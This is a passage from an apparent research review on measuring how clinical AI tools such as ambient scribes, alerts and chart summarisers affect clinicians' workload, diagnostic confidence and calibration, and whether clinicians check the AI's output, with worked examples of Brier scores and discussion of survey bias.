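For tools that interpret scans or support decisions, Bang rates the certainty as very low. The studies with usable comparisons point in different directions.

| Tool | Participants or cases | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert in a children's emergency department | 40 clinicians and nurses | NASA-TLX 43 | NASA-TLX 57 |
| Lesion detection on prostate MRI | 91 scans | 15.7 minutes per scan | 23.1 minutes per scan, no significant change in NASA-TLX |
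| Decision aid for massive blood transfusion | 44 physicians and nurses | NASA-TLX 64.5 (paper guide) | NASA-TLX 57.1 |
| Mobile guideline app for paediatricians | 32 physicians | Mental demand 11.8 | Mental demand 6.3 |

The longer reading times in the prostate study do not on their own show that diagnostic AI increases cognitive demands, though Bang describes the study as a sign that it may. The review is also inconsistent about the guideline app. Its table reports that the app roughly halved mental demand, but its discussion says the app did not lower mental workload, so it would be best to check the original study before relying on that result.

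Scribes and alerts may affect workload differently because a scribe replaces a task, while an alert adds one. A clinician has to write a note with or without AI, so a usable draft removes work. Alerts create new work, and many can be false. If 10 of 1,000 children in an emergency department have sepsis, and an alert detects eight of them but also goes off for 5% of those without it, staff have to deal with about 58 alerts, about 50 of them false. Even the correct alerts create work, since someone has to examine the child, order tests and start treatment. That extra work may be well worth it, which is one reason not to treat every rise in workload as a failure.

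The transfusion aid and the guideline app also support decisions, but clinicians turn to them for help with a task they already have. In the transfusion study, the alternative was working through a paper guide. A mental health tool that supplies information before an assessment had a similar effect on how clinicians felt. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* reports that they rated their wellbeing at 4.7 out of 6 with the tool and 3.8 with ordinary referral information. So how a tool fits into clinicians' work may matter more than whether it drafts text or makes predictions.

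Bang instead suggests verification burden as the explanation. A clinician who receives an alert must check it against the patient's condition at the moment of decision, whereas a scribe's user reviews a draft. This is plausible, particularly because the user can compare the draft with a conversation that ended minutes ago. But Bang acknowledges that none of the 21 studies measured verification burden with a validated instrument, so this explanation remains an interpretation. In the sepsis study, interruptions, extra treatment or a busier period could also have raised the scores. Distrust of the alert seems a less likely cause, since staff rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5.

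Studies of editing give some indirect evidence that checking and correcting AI drafts takes work. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care teams found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work (Patient Care Online, *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing*, 2026). Poursoltan and colleagues found that corrections to clinical interpretations took longest per message, while scheduling details took the most time overall because they needed correcting so often (Cheng, *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, 2026). A hospital could perhaps remove much of the scheduling work by connecting the tool to its appointment system, but correcting a clinical interpretation needs a clinician's judgement.

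However, editing time is an imperfect measure of how much work it takes to check a draft. A physician who reads a draft closely and finds nothing wrong makes no edits, and neither does one who signs it unread. The physician who skips the reading would probably also report a lower workload.

### How bias enters workload surveys

Workload scores can depend heavily on who answers the questionnaire, as an emergency department study published in September 2026 shows. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) followed the introduction of Abridge at 14 emergency departments in one US health system. The average score on a three-item NASA-TLX fell from 72.1 to 31.9, a drop of 40 points (95% confidence interval 30 to 50).

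The researchers sent the survey to all 329 active clinicians. Only 25 answered before the rollout and 15 afterwards, and the two groups were mostly different people. All 15 later respondents used the scribe, although half of the department's clinicians never did. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation in a random sample, but not for the possibility that satisfied users were more willing to answer.

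To see how large this effect could be, suppose that scores across the department average 52 with a standard deviation of 20, and the scribe changes nobody's workload. If the first respondents all come from the third of clinicians with the highest workload, and the later ones all come from the third with the lowest, the averages will be about 74 and 30, a fall of 44 points. Real response patterns are unlikely to be so extreme, but with response rates of 8% and 5%, a milder version could easily occur.

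Kashiouris and colleagues state these limits and call the workload result suggestive. They argue that other data support it, since clinicians typed less and finished AI-assisted notes sooner. But active editing time did not differ between each clinician's AI-assisted notes and their other notes. The scribe may have made notes easier to start without making the final review quicker.

Other studies also lost many participants between surveys. In the Sutter Health study that supplied half of the pooled workload evidence, 57 of 100 clinicians completed both surveys, according to *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*. The largest study in Bang's review enrolled 1,430 clinicians at two medical centres, but its headline result, a 21-percentage-point fall in burnout, comes from 265 people at one of them. RheumNow noted low response rates at both centres.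 Clinicians who gave up on the scribe have little reason to complete a second survey about it, so missing answers will probably make a tool look better. The Wisconsin trial largely avoided this problem, with 99.7% of surveys completed.

Nearly all the participants were volunteers. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the preprint of the trial by Lukac and colleagues, says that the researchers recruited through department emails and referrals from managers. The Wisconsin trial accepted only clinicians willing to use the scribe. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair, because the control group volunteered too, but the results may not apply to colleagues who would never have signed up, and there may be many of them. In one emergency department described in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, the top 10% of users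 accounted for 70.5% of the visits recorded with a scribe.

Knowing whether they have the scribe can affect clinicians' ratings even in a randomised trial. Those who hoped for a scribe and received one may rate their work more favourably, and those in the control group may be disappointed. Bang marked down the Wisconsin trial because its participants reported their own outcomes and knew when they had the scribe. The workload scores in the trial by Lukac and colleagues have the same weakness, but Bang rated that trial's measurement as low risk, apparently because its main outcome came from computer logs. The trial's time result therefore deserves more weight than its workload result.

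Clinicians' perceptions of time saved do not always match the logs. According to epocrates, an AI drafted discharge summaries overnight for 11 hospital physicians in a ten-week pilot at Stanford. More than 65% of clinicians thought it saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The measured average saving was 2.9 minutes and not statistically significant, according to TechTarget. Three of the ten physicians who answered the survey reported a higher cognitive load than before. Studies should report how many participants got worse, because a favourable average can hide them. Duggan and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, found similarly mixed views, including one user who called their scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

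Commercial ties are common in this research. Yale Daily News' *AI notetakers reduce doctor burnout, Yale study finds* (2025) reports that Abridge's chief clinical officer organised the use of its scribe in the six health systems that Olson and colleagues studied, and Bang notes that Sutter Health has invested in Abridge. One of the researchers on the 1,430-clinician study sat on an advisory board for the scribe company Augmedix, according to Mass General Brigham's *Ambient documentation technologies reduce physician burnout*. Such ties add to the worry that disappointing pilots go unpublished, though they do not make a result wrong. In the Wisconsin trial, the hospital bought its licences and the vendor provided no funding.

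News coverage can inflate the results further. Yale Daily News reported that scribes cut burnout by 74%. In the study, the percentage of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, a relative fall of about 25%. The 74% seems to come from an adjusted odds ratio of 0.26, which measures the change in the odds of burnout rather than in the number of people affected.

### Lower workload, but falling use

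Novelty effects are harder to assess because most studies are short. Follow-up in the scribe studies typically lasted 8 to 12 weeks, when clinicians may still be excited about a new tool or learning to use it. The Wisconsin trial found little sign that the effect on burnout changed over time. Because groups in that trial started at different times, the first had the scribe for about 18 weeks and the last for about six, although Bang describes the trial as having six months of follow-up. Afshar and Baumann add that vendors can update a scribe without notice, so participants may not be using the same product in week 15 as in week 2.

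A trial released in August 2026 shows that use of an AI tool can fall quickly even when average workload scores improve. Chin, Zhu and colleagues tested a tool from Epic, a maker of electronic record systems, that summarises a patient's chart before an outpatient visit. They randomly assigned 284 physicians to the tool or usual care for 90 days, according to UCLA's trial registration, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that task load fell by 27.4 points out of 400, or about 7 out of 100, and that burnout and work exhaustion also fell slightly.

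Physicians interacted with 14.2% of the tool's 74,474 summaries, and the rate fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. The tool saved only 1.2 seconds per charting encounter. Among its users, 57.1% raised concerns about inaccurate information or other limitations. Most physicians kept using the tool, but the share who used it at least once a month fell from 88.7% to 66.2%.

Yesil Science blames the need to double-check every summary. That could explain why physicians lost interest, but it fits less well with a fall in task load. Perhaps they learned to open summaries only for patients with long, complicated records, where even an imperfect summary helps. In that case, low use would be sensible. Having access to a new tool, and knowing that others lacked it, may also have made physicians rate their work more favourably whether or not they used it.

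The setting may also matter. Conference notes by the physician CT Lin, *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (2026), describe a hospital system where outpatient use of chart summaries dropped quickly but inpatient staff were very happy with them. The inpatient version drafted an account of the patient's hospital stay, which staff would otherwise have had to write. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the idea that copilots reduce workload most when they replace a task clinicians already have.

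Researchers could test the competing explanations for the UCLA result by asking physicians to rate their workload for individual visits and matching the ratings to the usage logs. If the summaries helped, each physician should report a lower workload on visits where they opened one than on similar visits where they did not. If the ratings improved equally on both, the physicians' expectation that the tool would help would be the more likely cause.

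## Measuring diagnostic confidence and comparing it with correctness

Clinicians report both their confidence and their workload themselves, but researchers can check confidence against whether the diagnosis was correct, whereas there is no right answer to how hard a case felt. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of diagnoses that are correct. For example, when clinicians say they are 90% sure, about 90% of those diagnoses should be correct.

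Many studies collect confidence ratings but do not compare them with accuracy. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviewed 77 studies in which clinicians or students rated their confidence during a diagnosis. Only 33 analysed calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. Another 24 measured both but did not analyse calibration, and 20 did not measure or report accuracy, mostly because their cases had no established right answer.

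### How to ask for confidence

The confidence question should name the answer that participants are rating, for example "How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that the first diagnosis on your list is correct?" If the question is only "How confident are you?", one participant may rate the diagnosis, another the treatment plan and a third the AI.

The confidence question also has to cover the same outcome as the scoring. In the nephrology trial described earlier, an answer counted as correct if any of three listed diagnoses was right. A clinician who gives the first diagnosis a 40% chance and the other two 20% each is 80% sure that the list contains the right one. Comparing the 40% with top-3 accuracy would show 40 points of underconfidence even if the clinician were perfectly calibrated.

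For a yes-or-no question, the confidence scale should start at 50%, because guessing is right about half the time. Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, used such a scale with 52 physicians in France, who decided whether 60 written headache cases needed urgent investigation. After each decision, the physicians moved a slider between "I make my decision randomly" (recorded as 50%) and total confidence (recorded as 100%). The slider showed no numbers, to avoid influencing the ratings.

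When clinicians estimate the probability of a finding, researchers can calculate their confidence from that estimate without asking about it separately. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, treats a radiologist who gives a 20% chance of a collapsed lung as having decided, with 80% confidence, that the lung has not collapsed.

Many studies instead use a 5-point scale, which is quick and can show a rise in confidence if the same people rate the same cases twice. But it cannot show overconfidence, because a rating of 4 does not correspond to a particular probability of being right. For example, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiology residents reading mammograms to place each breast in one of five BI-RADS categories, which range from normal to highly suggestive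 of cancer, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Their average rating without AI was 3.95, which does not show whether they were overconfident.

That is 79% confidence if a rating of 1 means 20% and 5 means 100%, or 74% if 1 means 0%. The residents chose the same category as an expert panel in 46.6% of readings and came within one category in 88.6%. They were therefore overconfident by about 27 to 32 points if they were rating their confidence in the exact category, but underconfident by about 10 to 15 points if they meant within one category. Researchers who want a short scale can avoid this ambiguity by printing a percentage beside each of the five points and saying what counts as a right answer.

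Participants should rate their confidence on each case before and after they see the AI's output. Some studies ask only afterwards. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed patients with suspected inherited heart disease, with or without an experimental Google system called AMIE. Those who used it reported that it had increased their confidence in 52.3% of cases and reduced it in 14.9%. Without earlier ratings, nobody can tell how large these changes were or whether confidence ended up too high. Answers to a question that mentions the AI may also reflect participants' general opinion of it.

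Measuring accuracy and confidence at several stages can separate the effects of different parts of a copilot's output. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did this outside medicine, with 27 people solving visual puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it, and could revise their answer and confidence each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a 5-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then to 3.81. Measuring only once before and once after the AI's help would have shown that both rose, but not that the explanation raised confidence without improving accuracy.

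One overall rating at the end of a session is a poor substitute for ratings of each case. The physicians in the headache study were overconfident by an average of 8.9 percentage points when they rated each decision. At the end, they estimated how many of the 60 cases they had got right, and their estimates were too low by an average of 9.6 points. Researchers could therefore report overconfidence or underconfidence for the same decisions, depending on when they asked for the ratings.

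Confidence ratings, like workload ratings, are best compared within the same person. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of middle-ear disease, men rated their confidence higher than women did, both with and without the AI.

### How to score it

Researchers can summarise the ratings in several ways, and a copilot can improve one measure while making another worse.

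**Overconfidence** is average stated confidence minus the share of answers that are right. A negative result means underconfidence. Opposite errors can cancel out in this average, such as too much confidence on hard cases and too little on easy ones.

**The right–wrong gap** is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. A large gap means clinicians tend to feel less sure when they are mistaken, so their doubt is a useful sign of error.

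**A calibration curve** shows at which levels of confidence clinicians are right more or less often than they expect. The researcher groups answers by stated confidence and plots the share that were right in each group. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. If clinicians made 50 diagnoses with about 90% confidence and 35 were right, the point for that group would be at 70%, about 20 percentage points below the diagonal.

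**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = sum of (stated probability − outcome)² ÷ number of answers

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring penalises confident errors more heavily, so a wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. Clinicians also get the best expected score by reporting their confidence honestly. One whose answers are right 70% of the time can expect 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%.

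In the invented example below, a clinician diagnoses 20 cases without a copilot and 20 similar cases with one. For simplicity, the clinician's confidence ratings don't vary among the right diagnoses in each condition, or among the wrong ones.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 14 of 20 (70%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Confidence when right | 75% | 89% |
| Confidence when wrong | 65% | 85% |
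| Average confidence | 72% | 88% |
| Overconfidence | 2 points | 13 points |
| Right–wrong gap | 10 points | 4 points |
| Brier score | 0.171 | 0.190 |

Without AI, average confidence is (14 × 75 + 6 × 65) ÷ 20 = 72%, 2 percentage points above the accuracy of 70%. The Brier score is (14 × 0.25² + 6 × 0.65²) ÷ 20 = 0.171. With AI, average confidence is 88% and the Brier score is (15 × 0.11² + 5 × 0.85²) ÷ 20 = 0.190.

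With this copilot, accuracy rose by 5 points but confidence rose by 16, and the clinician now feels almost as sure of the wrong answers as of the right ones. The five wrong answers account for 95% of the assisted Brier score. If the clinician had said 75% for every assisted case, the score would have been slightly better, at 0.188. A study that reported only accuracy and average confidence would make the copilot look successful on both measures.

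The Brier score needs careful interpretation because it combines three parts. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI models, credits the score to Brier in 1950 and its division into parts to Murphy in 1973. One part reflects calibration, and another reflects how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The third is the share of right answers multiplied by the share of wrong answers, so it depends only on accuracy. In the example, it falls from 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210 to 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.188. The copilot's effect on accuracy should therefore have improved the Brier score by about 0.02 even if the clinician had become no better at judging which answers were right. If a study reports only an improved Brier score, the improvement may come entirely from better accuracy.

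Another common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), uses only the order of the ratings. In the example, every right answer has a higher rating than every wrong one, so AUROC would be perfect in both conditions and would not reveal the problem. AUROC therefore cannot replace a measure of calibration.

Researchers should calculate the Brier score from the individual ratings, because ratings vary from case to case and using averages makes the score look better than it is. If the ratings within each group in the example had a standard deviation of 10 points, both Brier scores would be 0.01 higher.

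Twenty cases are also far too few for a real study. One extra mistake changes overconfidence by 5 points, and the assisted right–wrong gap depends on only five wrong answers. Calibration curves need even more data. If 7 of 10 answers in a group are right, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. To get enough data, researchers usually have to pool answers from many clinicians, which can make a mixture of overconfident and underconfident people look well calibrated.

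### How well calibrated physicians are without AI

A copilot study needs a baseline, because physicians are often poorly calibrated before they use a copilot. In an experiment published in 2013, 118 US general internists diagnosed two easier and two harder written cases and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If those ratings are read as 72% and 64%, the physicians were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

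Two of the four cases were hard enough that nearly everyone got them wrong, so 58 points is not a good estimate of overconfidence in ordinary practice. The headache study used cases designed to be more representative. Its physicians got 78.6% right with an average confidence of 87.5%, and 46 of the 52 were overconfident.

In both studies, confidence varied little with difficulty. Typically, about 58% of physicians correctly judged headache cases with a single warning sign of serious disease, compared with about 87% for cases with none or with two or more. Average confidence did not differ significantly between these types of case. Physicians were typically only 4 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so low confidence was a real but weak sign of error. They were also slightly more confident when they missed an urgent case (84%) than when they raised a false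 alarm (82%), although missing an urgent case is usually more dangerous.

Feedback may help clinicians match their confidence to their accuracy, but perhaps least on difficult cases, where they need it most. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns' confidence explained 18% of the variation in their accuracy on easy cases and only 2% on difficult ones. Feedback strengthened this relationship on easy cases but not on difficult ones.

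This matters for copilots because clinicians often turn to them on difficult cases. If physicians cannot tell which cases are difficult, they may not know when to ask for help, and those who feel sure may dismiss a correct suggestion. The puzzle study found some evidence of the second problem. For each extra point of initial confidence on the 5-point scale, participants had about 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with their own.

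### What happens to confidence when clinicians use AI

Average confidence rose with AI in the mammography study, in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), and in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025). The studies differed in whether confidence remained a useful guide to correctness.

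| Study | Average confidence, without and with AI | Accuracy, without and with AI | Relationship between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cîrlig and colleagues, mammography | 3.95 and 4.16 out of 5 | 46.6% and 47.6% (exact agreement with experts) | Not reported |
| Roemer and colleagues, rheumatology | 6.1 and 7.0 out of 10 | 32.4% and 77.5% | Clear without AI, absent with it |
| Ruffle and colleagues, brain tumours | 6.88 and 7.23 out of 10 | 69.8% and 74.3% | Stronger with AI |

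The ten residents in the mammography study read 112 examinations without AI. At least four weeks later, they read them again with software that marked suspicious areas and graded the level of suspicion. They could also see their earlier answers and confidence ratings. Treating each breast separately gave 2,230 pairs of readings. The residents changed their classification in 9.7% of pairs and their confidence in 19.2%, with confidence rising in 16.7% of all pairs and falling in 2.6%.

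In 325 readings, residents changed their confidence but not their classification. They had to give a reason, and in 83% of these readings they said they trusted the AI over their initial judgement. In 5.5%, they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, compared with 37% of the readings in which they changed the classification. So the confidence-only changes seem to have come mostly from reassurance and rarely from new evidence in the image.

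When residents read the images a second time, with AI, they identified 82.3% of the breasts that the experts had placed in the two most suspicious categories, up from 72.0%, with no increase in false alarms. But the study had no second reading without AI, so Cîrlig and colleagues could not separate the software's effect from that of a second look. People may well feel surer of an answer just because they have reached it twice. The study also does not report how often confidence rose on readings that disagreed with the experts, so readers cannot judge whether the reassurance was safe.

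The rheumatology trial had a proper control group. Roemer and colleagues randomly assigned 68 German medical students to diagnose three written cases either with ordinary resources such as Google, or with those resources first and then ChatGPT-4o. Students with the AI were right far more often, and their average confidence was 0.9 points higher than the control group's. Within the AI group, confidence rose by 1.8 points, from 5.2 to 7.0, so the effect would have looked twice as large without a control group. As in the nephrology trial, the AI group started out less confident than the controls.

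Students who used ChatGPT were much less overconfident than the control group, but their confidence was a poor guide to which of their diagnoses were correct. On the usual measure, the control group was overconfident by 28 points, while the ChatGPT group was underconfident by 7. With each extra point of confidence, the odds of a correct diagnosis more than doubled in the control group but stayed almost the same in the ChatGPT group. A supervisor who used the ChatGPT group's confidence to decide which diagnoses to review would have done little better than choosing at random.

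One of the three cases may help to explain this. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and 73.5% of the students in the AI group diagnosed her correctly on their own. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease of childhood, and only 52.9% were right after consulting it. The trial shows that average confidence can look well calibrated when individual ratings are uninformative. With only three cases and about 23 wrong answers in the AI group, it cannot show that confidence ratings generally become uninformative when people use a chatbot.

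Ruffle and colleagues found a better result among specialists. Eleven consultant radiologists each looked at 100 brain scans taken without contrast dye and predicted whether the patient had tumour that would take up the dye. They did this first alone and then, within a week, with an AI model's prediction. With AI, their average confidence on a 10-point scale rose from 7.09 to 7.61 when they were right and fell from 6.39 to 6.12 when they were wrong. The gap therefore roughly doubled, from 0.7 to 1.5 points.

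The radiologists always worked alone first, so practice and a second look could account for some of the improvement. The claim that their calibration became almost perfect also depends on how the scale is read. Ruffle and colleagues assumed that accuracy should rise by 10 percentage points with each extra point of confidence. It rose by 5.1 without AI and 10.5 with it. But this was a yes-or-no question, and half of the scans showed the tumour taking up dye, so a radiologist who guessed would be right about half the time. If the lowest rating means 50% and the highest means 100%, each point should be worth about 5.6 percentage points, which is close to the result without AI. The wider gap in confidence between right and wrong answers does not depend on this assumption and is the more convincing finding.

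It is not clear why AI helped the radiologists' self-assessment but not the students'. The difference may be due to expertise or to the pattern of the AI's mistakes. ChatGPT made the same mistake for most students on one of only three cases, whereas the brain tumour model's errors were spread over many scans, so disagreement with that model may have been a more useful signal of doubt.

Smaller pieces of evidence also conflict. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, but their confidence did not vary with whether the aid was right. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners were less confident when incorrect AI guidance had misled them into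 changing a decision. The AI's assessments were often unstable in those cases too, so the examiners may have noticed its uncertainty. Outside medicine, *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* found overconfidence of 22 points when the AI gave wrong advice with high confidence and 11 points when it did so with low confidence, although the study was not designed to show that the displayed confidence caused the difference.

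### Whether well-calibrated clinicians gain more from AI

Clinicians' calibration may also affect how much they benefit from a copilot. A radiologist who knows which of their own readings are doubtful can follow the AI on those and ignore it on the others.

Martin tested this idea with public data from an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The analysis covers 324 patients and 15 types of finding, and an answer counts as right if it matches the judgement of five expert radiologists. A radiologist's calibration score is the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy when working without AI. Martin calculated it without the case used to measure improvement, because one unusually bad reading would otherwise both lower the radiologist's baseline and exaggerate the gain from AI.

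On average, the AI raised accuracy only slightly, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists with similar unassisted accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.49 percentage points more from the AI (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.93). This difference is small, but nearly as large as the AI's average benefit.

The result is fairly fragile. Calibration was related to benefit only after Martin adjusted for accuracy. The estimate stayed positive but was no longer statistically significant with a different calibration measure, which compared stated probabilities with how often findings were present. Martin did not preregister the analysis, and is one of the researchers who first reported the pattern, in an earlier experiment with non-experts. The association does not show that training radiologists to be better calibrated would help them use AI, but it is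 a good reason to record confidence without the copilot, since that baseline may help explain why some clinicians gain and others do not.

### When higher confidence is a benefit

Studies often report higher confidence as a benefit in itself, and there is some logic to this. In the experiment with 118 internists, the more confident ones requested fewer additional tests. If a copilot reassures a physician who is right but hesitant, the patient may avoid a needless scan or start treatment sooner. In an emergency, hesitating over a correct diagnosis can cause harm.

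The same mechanism can harm the patient when the diagnosis is wrong, because a physician who feels sure may not order the test that would have exposed the mistake. The internists were almost as confident on the harder cases, where nearly all of them were wrong, so fewer tests were not clearly a good sign. The wider evidence is also mixed. Aiyer and colleagues found some studies that linked unnecessary medication to underconfidence, others that linked it to overconfidence, and one that linked higher confidence to more referrals. To support a claim that a copilot will reduce needless testing, a study should therefore count the tests participants request, separately for right and wrong diagnoses.

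Higher average confidence is justified if accuracy has risen by a similar amount, or if clinicians were underconfident before. It is harder to justify when a copilot makes clinicians more confident in the answers they already had. Agreement between a clinician and an AI is evidence that a diagnosis is correct, but it is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a clinician answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right, while the AI gets 80 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 62 questions and be right on 56 of those, or 90%, so the clinician should be much more confident when the AI agrees. Now suppose they find the same cases difficult, and both are wrong on 15 questions. They will agree on 80 and be right on 65 of those, or 81%. If the AI repeats what the clinician has typed, as the custom GPT-4 in the trial by Everett and colleagues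 often seemed to do, agreement adds no information, and the clinician's confidence should stay at 70%.

Disagreement should lower the clinician's confidence. If the mistakes are unrelated, the clinician will be right on only 14 of the 38 questions where the two disagree (37%). A clinician who keeps every original answer should become more confident in some and much less confident in others, while average confidence stays at 70%. So when answers hardly change but average confidence rises, either the clinicians were underconfident at the start or they are giving agreement more weight than disagreement. In the mammography study, residents kept their classification in 90% of readings, and they raised their confidence more than six times as often as they lowered it. Some of those increases may have been justified, but the 5-point scale cannot show how much.

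Researchers can look at the cases where the clinician and the AI agreed on a wrong diagnosis. If the clinician's confidence rises as much in these cases as it does when both are right, the clinician is treating agreement as proof. Averages over all cases hide this, because a good copilot is usually right when it agrees with the clinician.

It also helps to count confident errors, which are wrong answers given with enough confidence that a clinician would probably act without another test or opinion. Researchers should set this confidence threshold before they see the results. With a threshold of 80%, the clinician in the invented example would have made five confident errors in 20 cases with the copilot and none without it.

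## Recording whether clinicians check the AI's output

A clinician who has compared an AI's answer with the patient's record has better grounds for confidence than one who has only read the answer, but both might say they are 90% sure. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what each did between seeing the output and accepting it. Much of that happens in the clinician's head, so researchers must infer it from traces such as clicks, edits and eye movements.

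| Trace | How researchers capture it | Number to report | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source links opened | The copilot logs each click on a citation | Share of AI claims whose source the clinician opened before sign-off | A click need not mean reading |
| Chart pages viewed | The record system's audit log lists each page opened and when | Share of outputs after which the clinician viewed the relevant page | The clinician may have had another reason to open the page, or may have read it earlier |
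| Time before acceptance | Timestamps for when the output appears and when the clinician accepts it | Median seconds per 100 words | A short review may reflect expertise, and a long one an interruption |
| Edits to drafts | Software compares the draft with the signed version | Share of words changed, and clinical corrections per draft | An unedited draft may simply be correct |
| Follow-up questions | The chat log | Share of outputs the clinician challenges or asks for evidence about | Many follow-ups only ask for more information |
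| Cursor movements | Screen recordings or a tracking script | Share of the relevant items the cursor visited | People can read without moving the mouse |
| Gaze | An eye tracker | Time spent looking at the relevant area, or share of the image covered | Looking at something does not mean recognising it |

### Source links and chart pages

Copilots that cite their sources are the easiest to study. Scout, a record-search tool at Duke University Health System, answers questions about one patient and attaches a citation to every claim. Clicking a citation opens an "evidence card" with the note or test result behind the claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, analysed 80,465 tasks that 2,635 people completed with Scout over 11 months.

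The main results for Scout concern adoption, repeat use and cost, which are poor evidence of whether users check its answers. Of the 342 users with six months of follow-up, 46% used Scout in the sixth month. They may have checked its answers and found them reliable, or they may just have found it quick. However, each log entry links one user, one patient, one response and its citations. Combining these entries with a record of the evidence cards each user opened would show what share of claims they looked into.

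The checking rate depends heavily on whether researchers count summaries or claims. A clinician who reads ten summaries of ten claims each, and opens the source for one claim in each summary, has checked 100% of the summaries but only 10% of the claims. Many claims may be too minor to be worth checking, so it helps to report the rate separately for those that could change treatment, such as claims about allergies and drug doses.

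A click shows only that the clinician opened the source. Researchers can exclude cards that were open for just a second or two, but a clinician who reads the source may still miss that it doesn't support the claim. *Detecting Citation Veneer in Guideline-Grounded Clinical and Public Health Large Language Model (LLM) Outputs* uses the term "citation veneer" for answers that include citations but are wrong or poorly supported. Clinicians who see the citations may assume that someone has already checked the answer.

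A lack of citation clicks is also ambiguous. A doctor who admitted the patient that morning may already know the facts, and another may open the original note directly. Logging chart page views as well as citation clicks would identify the second doctor but not the first.

The number of sources an AI cites probably also affects how many of them clinicians open. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 physicians each answered 16 questions with an AI that cited source passages. The researchers left out questions with more than five cited passages, about 11% of those available, because reading so many would have burdened participants. Clinicians may check a smaller share of sources when a tool gives them 20.

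### Review time and follow-up questions

The time a clinician takes to accept a summary can show that they did not read all of it, but cannot prove that they did. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 400-word summary takes well over a minute. A clinician who accepts it after ten seconds has not read all of it, though an experienced one may have looked at the two lines that mattered. If acceptance takes five minutes, the clinician may have read the summary closely or been interrupted by a phone call.

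*From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians often read a chatbot's answers selectively. In the study, 12 US clinicians thought aloud while working through two complex written cases with a chatbot. In 86% of encounters, they used it to look up facts such as doses and contraindications. In 70%, they scanned the answer for a particular word or number instead of reading it in full. One participant stated a complete antibiotic plan, asked the chatbot about the dose of one drug, and stopped reading after finding it. The participant described looking only for the part "that tells me if what I'm doing is okay".

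That participant was using the AI to check the plan and was not checking the AI's output. Stopping at the dose may be sensible if that is all the clinician needs, but they would miss a warning further down. About 40% of encounters included a follow-up question, which could mean doubt or just curiosity. Researchers who count follow-ups should separate challenges and requests for evidence from requests for further facts.

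These percentages are rough because they come from at most 24 encounters (12 clinicians with two cases each). It is also hard to judge from a transcript whether a clinician read an answer. Five AI agents labelled each encounter independently, and they agreed only weakly on whether the clinician had read the answer in full (kappa 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed more on whether the clinician asked a follow-up or changed their plan (kappa 0.76), which leaves clearer evidence in a transcript. A human researcher chose the final labels after seeing the agents' labels.

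The way clinicians work with the AI may affect how closely they read its responses. In the second phase of the study, five clinicians had to write a note to a specialist and use it as their prompt. They then examined whether the response had identified the main problem, and one objected to the order of its recommended steps. The seven clinicians in the first phase wrote whatever prompts they liked and engaged less. But the two phases involved different clinicians, so the note may not explain the whole difference.

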